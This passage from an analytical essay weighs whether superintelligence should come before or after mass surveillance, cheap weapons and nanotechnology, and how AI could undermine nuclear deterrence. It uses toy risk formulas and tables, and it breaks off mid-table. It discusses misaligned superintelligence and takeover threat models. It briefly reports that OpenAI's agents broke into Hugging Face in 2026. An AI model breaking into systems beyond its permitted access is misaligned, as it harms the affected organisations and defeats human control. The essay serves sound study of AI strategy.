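Nielsen asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would prevent catastrophes and leave people at least as free as they are now. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere, since mathematics can't prove how a police force will behave. Nielsen prefers this goal to provably safe AI, which would not help if someone else built an unsafe system.

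Nielsen is hopeful because past surveillance systems had obvious faults that a better design could avoid. They mostly had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among organisations with different motives, and often faced no competition. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most of its targets, yet technology companies have done less harm than he would have expected in 2000. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because Apple cannot arrest its customers and works mostly in countries where they can sue it or buy another phone.

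Bostrom describes one possible design, called structured transparency. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could run, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. If any three of five bodies can unlock the system, and each has an independent 10% chance of falling under the control of an abusive government, the chance that at least three do is less than 1%. But a coup could capture all five at once, so this calculation could understate the risk.

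Nielsen says the design would take extensive work that he has not done. Someone would have to specify which acts the system may look for and who may change that list. Outsiders would need a way to confirm that millions of cameras and servers run only the published software. The system would also have to catch real weapon makers while ignoring almost everything else people do, and no one has shown that it could. Existing limits fall far short of these requirements. In Hong Kong, for example, an inspector must approve each search, but the police who want the search also supply the inspector.

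A legislature could replace even a perfect design. Technical limits can slow abuse and make it more visible, which gives courts and voters time to react, but the limits protect people only while courts and voters still have some power.

### Three possible orders

The order in which weapons, surveillance and superintelligence arrive affects who can act and how much people can later reverse.

| Order | Who can act | What fails | What people can undo |
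|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons before surveillance | Small groups with the skill and materials | Deterrence first, then probably civil liberties | Emergency powers, slowly; never the deaths or the knowledge |
| Surveillance before weapons | Governments and the companies that run the systems | Privacy and protest, and possibly fair elections | Most of it while courts and elections work; very little after a regime has loyal automated police |
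| Both before superintelligence | Small groups, governments and AI companies | Public safety, political freedom or both | A regime can still fall before superintelligence arrives, but perhaps not afterwards |

If cheap weapons come first, governments will probably build surveillance in a panic. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the programme in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. Emergency surveillance is therefore reversible, but reversing it took 14 years in a country with independent courts and a free press, and probably would have taken longer if the attacks had continued.

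If surveillance comes first, people have time to design limits and test them before an emergency. Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project in calm times could even reduce the risk of totalitarianism by removing the need for a worse one started in a crisis. But surveillance built for other purposes may be useless against cheap weapons when they arrive. For example, scanning shoppers for wanted fraudsters does little to prepare a country for home-made pathogens, and it gives the government practice with methods it could also use to find protesters.

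If cheap weapons and mass surveillance both arrive before superintelligence, each can make the other worse. An attack with these weapons gives a government a reason to expand surveillance under emergency powers, which it may still hold when superintelligence arrives. Whoever runs the surveillance could then decide who builds the superintelligence and whose orders it follows. Both technologies are more likely to arrive before superintelligence in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

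Surveillance before weapons seems the least bad of the three orders as long as people can still vote the surveillance out, because nobody can withdraw a pathogen recipe the way a council can cancel a camera contract. That advantage disappears if governments automate their police before limiting surveillance. In 2026 the order was mixed. AI hacking tools and widespread cameras had arrived, but the deadliest cheap weapons and loyal automated armies had not.

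### Hammond's order-of-risks argument

In *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the think tank's chief economist, Samuel Hammond, argues that AI could break the institutions needed to manage superintelligence before superintelligence exists. He points out that once AI merely matches human experts, companies can copy it to create billions of workers. In a standard model of economic growth, doubling both labour and capital doubles output, so once labour is nearly unlimited, the supply of capital limits growth. Hammond fears that thousands of years' worth of economic change in a couple of months would destabilise societies and might cause states to collapse. If people mishandle superintelligence, he expects it will be because they had already mishandled weaker AI.

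Hammond argues in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that institutions depend on how hard it is for people to bargain and coordinate. A court may cope with 10,000 cases a year partly because lawyers are expensive. If AI made filing a case almost free and the number rose to a million, the court would fail even if every filing was legal and nobody had built a weapon. Hammond expects widely available AI to be at least as destabilising as the printing press, which he says helped cause civil wars and eventually the modern nation-state. He also recalls that people who discussed internet safety in the early 2000s worried about identity theft and cybercrime, and missed the political effects that later contributed to the Arab Spring.

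The printing press is a loose comparison. Hammond's main example is the English Civil War, which came two centuries after the press was invented, and many other things changed in that time. If printing did help cause the war, institutions failed to adapt even to a very slow change, which would make a fast one more worrying.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways a free society could fail. A state could use AI to watch and control everyone, or it could lose its authority to private groups that use AI better than it does. The risk of losing authority gives governments a reason to adopt AI quickly, while the risk of state control gives citizens a reason to limit how much their governments adopt. Hammond returned to this problem in *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology interview that contrasts centralised control with uncontrollable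 chaos. In the first part of *AI and Leviathan*, he proposes speeding up defensive uses of AI. He does not favour a pause in AI development.

Hammond's argument assumes a fairly slow takeoff, in which nobody develops superintelligence until the economic upheaval is well under way. But if AI companies automate their own research first, as Anthropic and OpenAI were partly doing in 2026, superintelligence could arrive while courts, armies and most businesses still work much as they do now and are unprepared for it. In a takeoff of several years, the order Hammond fears becomes much more likely, because billions of AI workers, cheap weapons and better surveillance would have time to reach those institutions before superintelligence did.

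## Is it safer for superintelligence to come before or after other dangerous technologies?

Hammond fears that weaker AI will damage institutions before superintelligence exists. If the years before superintelligence are that dangerous, it might be better to get through them quickly. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that superintelligence should ideally come before other dangerous technologies. A safe superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology and engineered pathogens, but neither would protect anyone from a dangerous superintelligence. However, getting superintelligence sooner leaves less time to make it safe.

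### Bostrom's preferred order

Bostrom made this argument before the book, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He assumed that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face its risks in any case. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help prevent people from using nanotechnology for war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it and then survive superintelligence. The paper concludes that the overall risk seems lowest if people develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

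Suppose nanotechnology has a 5% chance of ending civilisation and superintelligence has a 30% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.7, or 66.5%, so the total risk is 33.5%. If superintelligence comes first and a successful one makes nanotechnology safe, the total risk is 30%. It is therefore safer for superintelligence to come first, even though it is six times as dangerous. But if rushing to build it first raised its risk from 30% to 35%, the total risk would be higher than if nanotechnology came first.

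In his 2014 book, Bostrom still wants superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, but he mostly drops the case for hurrying. He accepts that "sooner is better" only if superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If researchers gradually learn how to control it, a later arrival could be safer despite the extra years of exposure to other dangers. Ideally, superintelligence would arrive after people have had time to prepare but before nanotechnology.

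Bostrom wanted one powerful technology, the enhancement of human intelligence, to come before superintelligence. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's outline of the book's arguments, he thought it could help people solve the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligence do what its makers want. This is an exception to the claim that other technologies cannot make superintelligence safer.

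Computer emulations of human brains might be another exception. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group as *Superintelligence 6*, explains that emulations might make the later arrival of AI safer but would also add a risky transition of their own. If emulations had a 5% risk and cut the risk from AI from 10% to 4%, the total risk would fall from 10% to 8.8%. If they cut the risk from AI only to 6%, the total would rise to 10.7%.

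### State risks and step risks

A state risk, such as the danger of an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, because each year brings another chance of disaster. A step risk comes from making a transition, and people face it once. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

In a fast takeoff, creating superintelligence is almost purely a step risk. Bostrom thought that whether such a takeoff lasted milliseconds or hours might matter little, but that earlier preparation could matter a lot. A slow takeoff is partly a state risk, because several developers may run dangerous systems for years and could cause a disaster at any point in that time.

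Delaying superintelligence adds state risk but can reduce the step risk. *Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom considered the state risks of a world without superintelligence low compared with the step risk of creating it. He therefore thought that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, since it would make AI arrive sooner.

Kenzi Amodei, whose objections the same summary describes, doubts that the state risks are low. Astronomers can detect a vast number of stars but have found no sign of alien civilisations, so some step between the formation of a star and a civilisation that visibly spreads through space must be extremely hard. People call this step the Great Filter. If it still lies ahead of humanity, something usually destroys civilisations at about this stage. It is unlikely to be an AI that takes over its planet and expands into space, because such an AI would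 be visible too. A filter ahead of us would therefore make the dangers before superintelligence more worrying and superintelligence itself less so.

The Great Filter is a weak guide to policy because the hard step may already be in the past. For instance, life might almost never begin. AI could also be the filter, if it destroyed its makers without ever leaving their planet. Even if the filter lies ahead, the argument doesn't identify the danger or when it will come, so it doesn't help in deciding how long is too long to wait.

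### When does waiting lower the total risk?

A simple formula compares the two kinds of risk. Let *s* be the yearly risk of catastrophe from sources other than superintelligence, *T* the number of years of delay, and *A* the risk of the AI transition when it finally happens. Civilisation has to survive every year of waiting and then the transition, so:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*T* × (1 − *A*)

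Suppose *A* is 10% now and would fall to 5% after ten years of safety work. Without a delay, the total risk is 10%. If *s* is 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving the ten-year wait is 98%, and the total risk falls to 6.9%. If *s* is 1% a year, that chance is about 90%, and the total risk rises to 14.1%. Waiting reduces the total risk only if *s* is below about 0.54% a year.

The break-even point depends heavily on how dangerous AI is and how much the delay helps:

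| AI risk now | AI risk after ten years | Waiting is safer if other risks are below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | No level: waiting never helps |
| 10% | 8% | 0.22% a year |
| 10% | 5% | 0.54% a year |
| 50% | 40% | 1.8% a year |
| 50% | 25% | 4.0% a year |

If delaying superintelligence makes AI safer, someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe should tolerate far more danger from pathogens during the delay than someone who thinks the chance is 10%.

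*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that it is worth delaying the launch of AGI as long as the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe transition is larger than *s*, the yearly risk from other sources. If safety work reduces AI risk by a constant proportion *k* each year, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to about *s* / (*s* + *k*). With *k* at 10%, that level is about 1% if *s* is 0.1%, and about 9% if *s* is 1%.

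Governments may launch superintelligence sooner than is best for humanity because they care most about their own survival. For example, a government that sees a 1% yearly risk of being destroyed in a nuclear war would accept a 9% risk from AI, even if the risk to humanity as a whole were only 0.1% a year. Binder therefore worries that publishing a safety method could backfire. If the method cut AI risk from 15% to 8%, this government would launch at once, although everyone else would be better off waiting. Whether the method did harm depends on what would have happened without it. If the government would have launched anyway once the risk fell to 9%, the method made the launch slightly safer.

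### McAleese's estimate

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) estimates these quantities, mostly using numbers from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. McAleese also guesses that each further year of research would lower this chance by about one percentage point.

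State risks look tiny by comparison. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, and from all natural causes together at 1 in 10,000. McAleese's total, which also includes climate change and other environmental damage, is about 0.003% a year. A one-year delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added, so if these were the only other dangers, the world could wait centuries to build superintelligence.

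Other dangerous technologies make a long delay to superintelligence less attractive. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30, and two broader groups of human-made dangers add 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. These total about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that delaying superintelligence by another year might still reduce the total risk, but that delaying it by hundreds of years probably would not.

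The timing of that 8% matters as much as its size. Spread evenly over a century, it comes to about 0.09% a year, well below the 0.54% break-even point in the example above. But if all of it fell within the ten years of waiting, because AI made several dangerous technologies usable at about the same time, the total risk would be 13% instead of 10%. Ord's estimates may also be too low for this purpose, because they cover a century in which superintelligence might arrive and remove some of the other dangers, and a world that deliberately waited would not have that help.

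The figure that most supports delay, one percentage point a year, is McAleese's own guess. It implies that researchers would need about 50 years to solve the problem. They might need far fewer if AI can do much of the safety research. But the early years of a delay might achieve almost nothing if researchers can learn little until they have systems close to superintelligence.

### What the formula leaves out

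The formula treats *s* as constant, but AI progress itself could raise it. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year as better AI helps more people make weapons, reaching 1.1% in the tenth year. The total risk with a ten-year delay is then 11%, slightly worse than launching immediately, even though the yearly risk starts well below the break-even point.

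Much therefore depends on what people delay. If they hold back only superintelligence and let weaker AI improve and spread, attackers keep getting better tools. If they slow all AI progress, *s* rises less, but defenders get less help too. The AI risk might also rise during a delay, for instance because cheaper chips let more careless developers join in.

The formula assumes that a safe superintelligence immediately removes every other danger. But producing vaccines and protective equipment might take months, and governments might refuse to follow the superintelligence's advice. Either problem would reduce the benefit of getting it early.

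The formula also counts every catastrophe as final. But the survivors of a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity could rebuild and perhaps approach AI more carefully. They might instead become poorer, more hostile to one another and more willing to take risks with AI.

### People who die while the world waits

The calculations so far count only catastrophes that threaten civilisation. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead considers the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Bostrom compares superintelligence to a heart operation that could save a patient who will otherwise die, but may kill them immediately.

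Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone, then launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The model leaves out many things that people care about, and Bostrom makes it more realistic by adding safety progress, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and the greater value of an extra year to someone with few years left.

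Even then, the best delay in his models is usually less than ten years, unless AI is very dangerous and safety work is slow. This is because someone who can expect to live 40 more years faces a yearly risk of death of about 2.5%. With that as *s* in the formula above, waiting ten years to cut AI risk from 10% to 5% raises the total risk from 10% to 26%. Old age is therefore a much stronger reason to hurry than nanotechnology or nuclear war, at least for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

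Bostrom expects a delay to be most useful after developers have an AGI but before they deploy it fully. Researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work, so safety might improve very quickly for some weeks or months. In many of his scenarios, the best length for this pause is a few months to a few years. It should be shorter if near-AGI systems have already made bioweapons, drone swarms or a major war more likely.

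In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström was 58 and worried about dying in an AI catastrophe before reaching 65, so he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom's paper is about.

Bostrom also assumes in his models that people can get most of the medical benefits only from superintelligence. If more limited AI could slow ageing, far fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom accepts this, and thinks it might make sense to launch AGI as late as 50 years from now if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. He also leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Anyone who cares about them has a reason to wait longer, because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay of a few decades would not.

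### Unsafe or unshared superintelligence

Bostrom's order protects people only if the superintelligence is safe. A misaligned one could develop nanotechnology and pathogens itself and use them against humanity. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) thinks this is too unlikely to justify delaying AI. He compares the control problem to making longer-lasting batteries for electric cars, which engineers did not yet know how to do but could reasonably expect to learn through further progress in the same field. On this view, delaying AI would also delay a solution to the control problem.

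Agar expected AI to learn to act in the world gradually, which would give people time to make it friendly. His example is IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but could not plan a trip there. AI did gradually become better at acting, and developers found many faults in the weaker systems. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Working with better AI may well be necessary to solve the control problem, but it has not made AI reliably friendly so far. Agar's argument also fits Bostrom's proposal to pause once an AGI exists, because researchers would then have the most advanced AI to study.

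A superintelligence that obeys its owner could be dangerous too. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence gives people, including easier ways to develop dangerous technologies, not only the chance that it escapes control. If many people had it, some could use it to make weapons. If only a few had it, they might use it to rule everyone else. Bostrom had warned in 2003 that developers might build a superintelligence to serve a small group, perhaps only themselves.

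Suppose there is a further 10% chance that the owners of a safe superintelligence misuse it disastrously. If a delay doesn't change that chance, the break-even point in the main example stays at 0.54%. But if governments use the ten years to agree on limits and halve the chance of misuse to 5%, the break-even point rises to about 1.1%. Such agreements could be as good a reason to wait as technical safety work.

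*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why governments have to make these agreements early. While the United States and China are both unsure who will get superintelligence first, each might prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to a gamble on getting everything. Most people would rather have 20% of the world's resources for certain than a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has superintelligence, it has much less reason to share.

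### Which problems can wait for superintelligence?

In the same paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse challenge the idea that alignment is the only preparation people need. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would make all other preparation pointless, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, spending heavily today on searching for drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon search much faster.

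Other problems can't wait because they arise before superintelligence can help, because the chance to solve them disappears, or because the solution takes years to put in place. The table applies this reasoning to several cases.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though a few people should study it now |
| Settling other star systems | Yes, if states agree to hold off | A temporary ban would leave time to get AI advice |
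| Engineered pathogens | No | Attackers may have them before superintelligence can help |
| Power grabs using AI | No | Whoever succeeds would control any later superintelligence |
| Norms for autonomous weapons | No | States are already setting them |
| Responsible leadership | No | Politicians and company heads usually stay in office for years |

Nanotechnology is the main example in Bostrom's argument and also one of the problems that can most safely wait. Preparing for pathogens is harder to postpone. Superintelligence might eventually design excellent defences, but people would still need factories to make masks, air filters and vaccines. They can build some of these factories in advance without knowing which pathogen will come.

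People can also make superintelligence useful sooner after it arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest preparing specialised data, giving officials secure access to advanced AI and training them to use it. During very rapid progress, a delay of a few months could mean that help arrives after an attack instead of before it. These preparations would lower the risk from other technologies without making superintelligence arrive earlier.

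### First or last, fast or slow

Takeoff speed affects both whether superintelligence is likely to come first and how dangerous it is. The table combines these effects using invented numbers. It assumes the AI transition has a 20% risk in a fast takeoff and 5% in a slow one. "First" means no wait in the fast case, and ten years of other risks at 0.2% a year in the slow case. "Last" means ten years of living with the other technologies, at a risk of 1% a year.

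| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 20%: few new weapons exist beforehand, but people have little time to make AI safe | 7%: people have time, but only if they can keep dangerous technologies from arriving during the takeoff |
| Superintelligence last | 28%: people live with the weapons for years and then face a sudden transition | 14%: people face the weapons for years but have time to test AI and build defences |

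In this example, the safest combination is a slow takeoff with superintelligence first, but it is also the hardest to achieve because other dangerous technologies tend to arrive during a slow takeoff. Superintelligence can more easily come first in a fast takeoff, but that is riskier than a slow takeoff with superintelligence last. This result depends on the extra time of a slow takeoff making AI much safer. If the transition were still 20% risky in a slow takeoff, even the best slow case would have a total risk of about 22%, slightly higher than the fast one.

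The worst case is a fast takeoff in which superintelligence comes last, because people face the dangers of the other technologies as well as those of superintelligence and gain little from the delay. A hostile superintelligence might also find automated laboratories, drone armies or even molecular factories already in place. If it came first, it would have to build them, which might give people some time to notice and respond.

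By December 2026, the order in which dangerous technologies would arrive was little reason to hurry superintelligence. AI-aided hacking had already arrived. AI was also giving trained biologists expert advice, so speeding up superintelligence by a few months would probably not get it ahead of every AI-assisted pathogen. Molecular nanotechnology was so far off that superintelligence would probably still come first even if it were delayed by several years.

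A longer delay is harder to judge. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposed in July to hold back superintelligence until 2040. That is about twelve years after the latest date the project's simple extrapolations give for a superhuman AI researcher. If AI risk fell from 10% to 5% over twelve years, other risks would have to stay below about 0.45% a year for the wait to be worthwhile. Nanotechnology would probably add little to those other risks before 2040. Engineered pathogens could add much more, because AI advice would keep getting cheaper and more people would have time to learn the laboratory skills.

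## Could rapid AI progress undermine nuclear deterrence?

The estimates in the previous section assume a small, steady risk of nuclear war, but AI progress could increase that risk. Nuclear-armed states avoid all-out war partly because each can retaliate after an attack, and a big enough lead in AI might let one country remove another's ability to retaliate. Doing so within a takeoff of a few months looks very difficult, but a government that feared that a rival might succeed could still start a war.

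### How a second strike deters

A second strike is a nuclear attack that a country launches after absorbing one. If enough of that country's weapons would survive to devastate the attacker, starting a nuclear war is suicidal. Deterrence therefore depends less on how many warheads a country owns than on how many would survive and whether anyone could still order their use. The United States spreads its weapons among submarines, bombers and missiles in underground silos. Russia and China also move missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

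The threat of a second strike limits what strong states can demand of weaker ones. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but little power to coerce it. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, give this example in 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026). If nuclear-armed states can still strike back after advanced AI arrives, even a country that is far ahead will have to leave its nuclear-armed rivals' territory and governments intact.

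To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, stop the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up a submarine's wake. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also describes satellites with lasers that could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones that could then follow them.

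Defenders can make all of this harder by jamming signals, sabotaging sensors in contested waters, or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast is less reassuring if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade.

AI could help more with finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and machine learning is well suited to recognising a known type of truck in them. The AI would only have to narrow the search area enough for the attacker to cover what was left with warheads. But netting over roads, dummy trucks, and launchers that drive faster are cheap defences that need no advanced AI.

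An attacker also has to succeed against every target. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 110 is only 33%. Even at 99.9% per target, the chance that at least one survives is about 10%. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

### Missile defence and cyberattack

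An attacker with a working missile defence would not have to destroy every enemy missile in a first strike, because it could intercept the few that survived and were fired back. But intercontinental missiles are hard to intercept. They arrive in about half an hour, travel at some 20 times the speed of sound and can release decoys that cost far less than the interceptors fired at them. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

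Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which favours the attacker. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the country with the best AI might build an interceptor for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million for a missile.

In the example, the interceptor's cost falls by a factor of a hundred, to $100,000. Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall, which would just bring the interceptor's cost level with the missile's. The supporting evidence comes from two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects further savings because components and quality control also involve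 a lot of office work, and military products are especially expensive to document. A tenfold fall is therefore conceivable, but it would not be enough if decoys stayed cheap.

Winter-Levy finds cyberattack on command systems the most plausible route, and hacking is also where AI has advanced furthest. American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars and communications links. An intruder might blind some of them or delay an order long enough for missiles to reach their targets.

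However, nobody can test malware on the real network without risking detection, and the victim could interpret an intrusion as the start of an attack. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a response automatically.

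### How sure would an attacker have to be?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike pays. Let *p* be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of carrying it out. The strike is worthwhile only if the gain from disarming the rival is greater than:

(*I* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*

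If retaliation costs 100 and the strike itself costs 1, the results are:

| Chance of disarming the rival | Gain needed to justify the strike |
|---|---|
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 2 |

In an ordinary dispute, hardly anything is worth 12% of the damage from a nuclear attack on one's own cities, so a government would be deterred even if its attack had a 90% chance of success. But a government might believe that losing to a rival's superintelligence would be as bad as retaliation. By this formula, it would then attack if its odds of success were slightly better than even.

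The formula assumes that leaders know *p*, but they probably never would. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would simply believe it. Leaders also have moral and political reasons to hold back. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union.

Strategists disagree about whether a strike that destroys most of an enemy's nuclear arsenal is worth anything. Most academics think that destroying 90% of an arsenal is pointless, because the rest would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI that raised the share of an arsenal a strike could destroy from 60% to 90% would matter a great deal. Rivals have to plan for the possibility that the United States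 is serious about damage limitation.

### No stable peace, or no time to find one

In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguished two ways in which AI takeoff could lead to nuclear war. New technology might make a stable peace impossible, for example by making attack so much easier than defence that even the leading country would want to strike before anyone caught up. Alternatively, a peaceful arrangement that suited every nuclear power might exist, but events could move too fast for governments to find or trust it.

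Cotton-Barratt thinks the lack of time is probably the easier problem to work on. People can study the strategic situation in advance, explain it to decision-makers and reach early agreements on how to share the power that AI brings. A slower takeoff also helps, because it gives governments more time to negotiate. It helps less in a world where there is no stable peace, unless people use the extra years to invent better defences.

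### Why a state that is falling behind might attack

A state can have good reason to start a war that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from fighting now. One country is ahead in AI, and the other expects it to have superintelligence within a year and then take all but 10. Both would prefer a peaceful split to war, with 55 for the leader and 45 for the other. But the leader can't guarantee that it will honour the split once nobody can punish it for cheating, so the other country does better to fight now and expect 40 than to wait and expect 10.

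If the same decline took ten years, the weaker country would lose only about three points by waiting one more year. The leader could offset that loss with a small concession each year, and the weaker country could watch whether the concessions continued. Preventive war is therefore more tempting in a fast takeoff.

Leaders have been tempted to attack a rival before it acquired nuclear weapons, but have mostly resisted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested attacking the Soviet Union before it became a nuclear power. The United States did not do so. In the early 1960s it considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but did not do that either.

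Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI would let the United States overcome nuclear deterrence, but they think rivals might attack if they believed it would. They suggest that the United States show in advance that it would not use such power to destroy other states, for instance by writing respect for foreign sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI models. Such a promise is hard to make credible, because a penalty for breaking it that looks large now might look trivial to a country with superintelligence, and a later president might have different goals. But rivals will be unsure whether total dominance is possible, so partial reassurance might be enough to prevent war.

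Governments are also likely to misjudge each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Two countries could therefore look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

AI can also create danger without threatening anyone's submarines, by supplying false evidence. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

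### What survives a takeoff lasting months?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case for deterrence rests on three claims: armed forces take years to absorb new technology, a first strike has to work almost perfectly, and rivals adapt. They concede that a fast takeoff could change the answer. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that "windows of vulnerability" open if AI produces military advantages faster than other states can respond. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, though it never came close to finding them all.

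The table compares how well each obstacle would hold up.

| Obstacle to a first strike | Takeoff of a few months | Takeoff of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Finding every submarine | Mostly holds, since there is no time to build many new sensors | Weaker, though submarines can improve too |
| Stopping surviving missiles | Holds, since there is no time to build interceptors | Depends on what happens to costs |
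| Slow military adoption | Holds for weapons, but not for intelligence software or hacking | Mostly gone |
| Rivals adapting | Weak: they can disperse launchers and build decoys, but not new submarines | Strong, because they can see what the leader is building |
| No way to rehearse | Holds | Holds |

A takeoff of a few months leaves the attacker, as well as the defender, little time to prepare. The leader in AI might have superb software but almost no extra satellites, drones or interceptors. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that how fast armed forces can absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves.

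Software is the exception, because an agency that already collects satellite images could start analysing them much better within weeks, and its rivals might not notice. The false report about the Chinese ship suggests that staff adopt such tools before anyone has worked out how to check them.

The danger could be greatest just after takeoff. If superintelligence makes centuries' worth of physical progress within months, as in Cotra's fast view, the missing sensors and interceptors could be developed quickly, while rivals would still be working at their old pace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that countries generally take very long to change their strategic defences, so they might not be able to fix weaknesses as fast as AI finds them.

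Adapting carries its own risks. A country that worries about its command network may let junior officers launch without orders from the top, and one that worries about its trucks may drive them faster. Both steps make a disarming strike harder and an accident more likely. Countries that are falling behind may also be drawn to an automatic system like Dead Hand.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

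Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that fear of a rival's superintelligence could keep the peace. Under their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt to build it. States have reason to act on the threat because a rival could use a superintelligence it controlled to dominate them, and an uncontrolled one could destroy them.

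The threats would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on AI companies, then secretly corrupt their training runs, and then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. Missile strikes would follow, and then wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues consider data centres easy to hit and very hard to protect. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars.

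They argue that this standoff already exists by default and that governments should make it more stable. They recommend that states agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a race to superintelligence from ordinary AI services. The standoff would delay superintelligence while governments negotiated something better.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives a probability for each:

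| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
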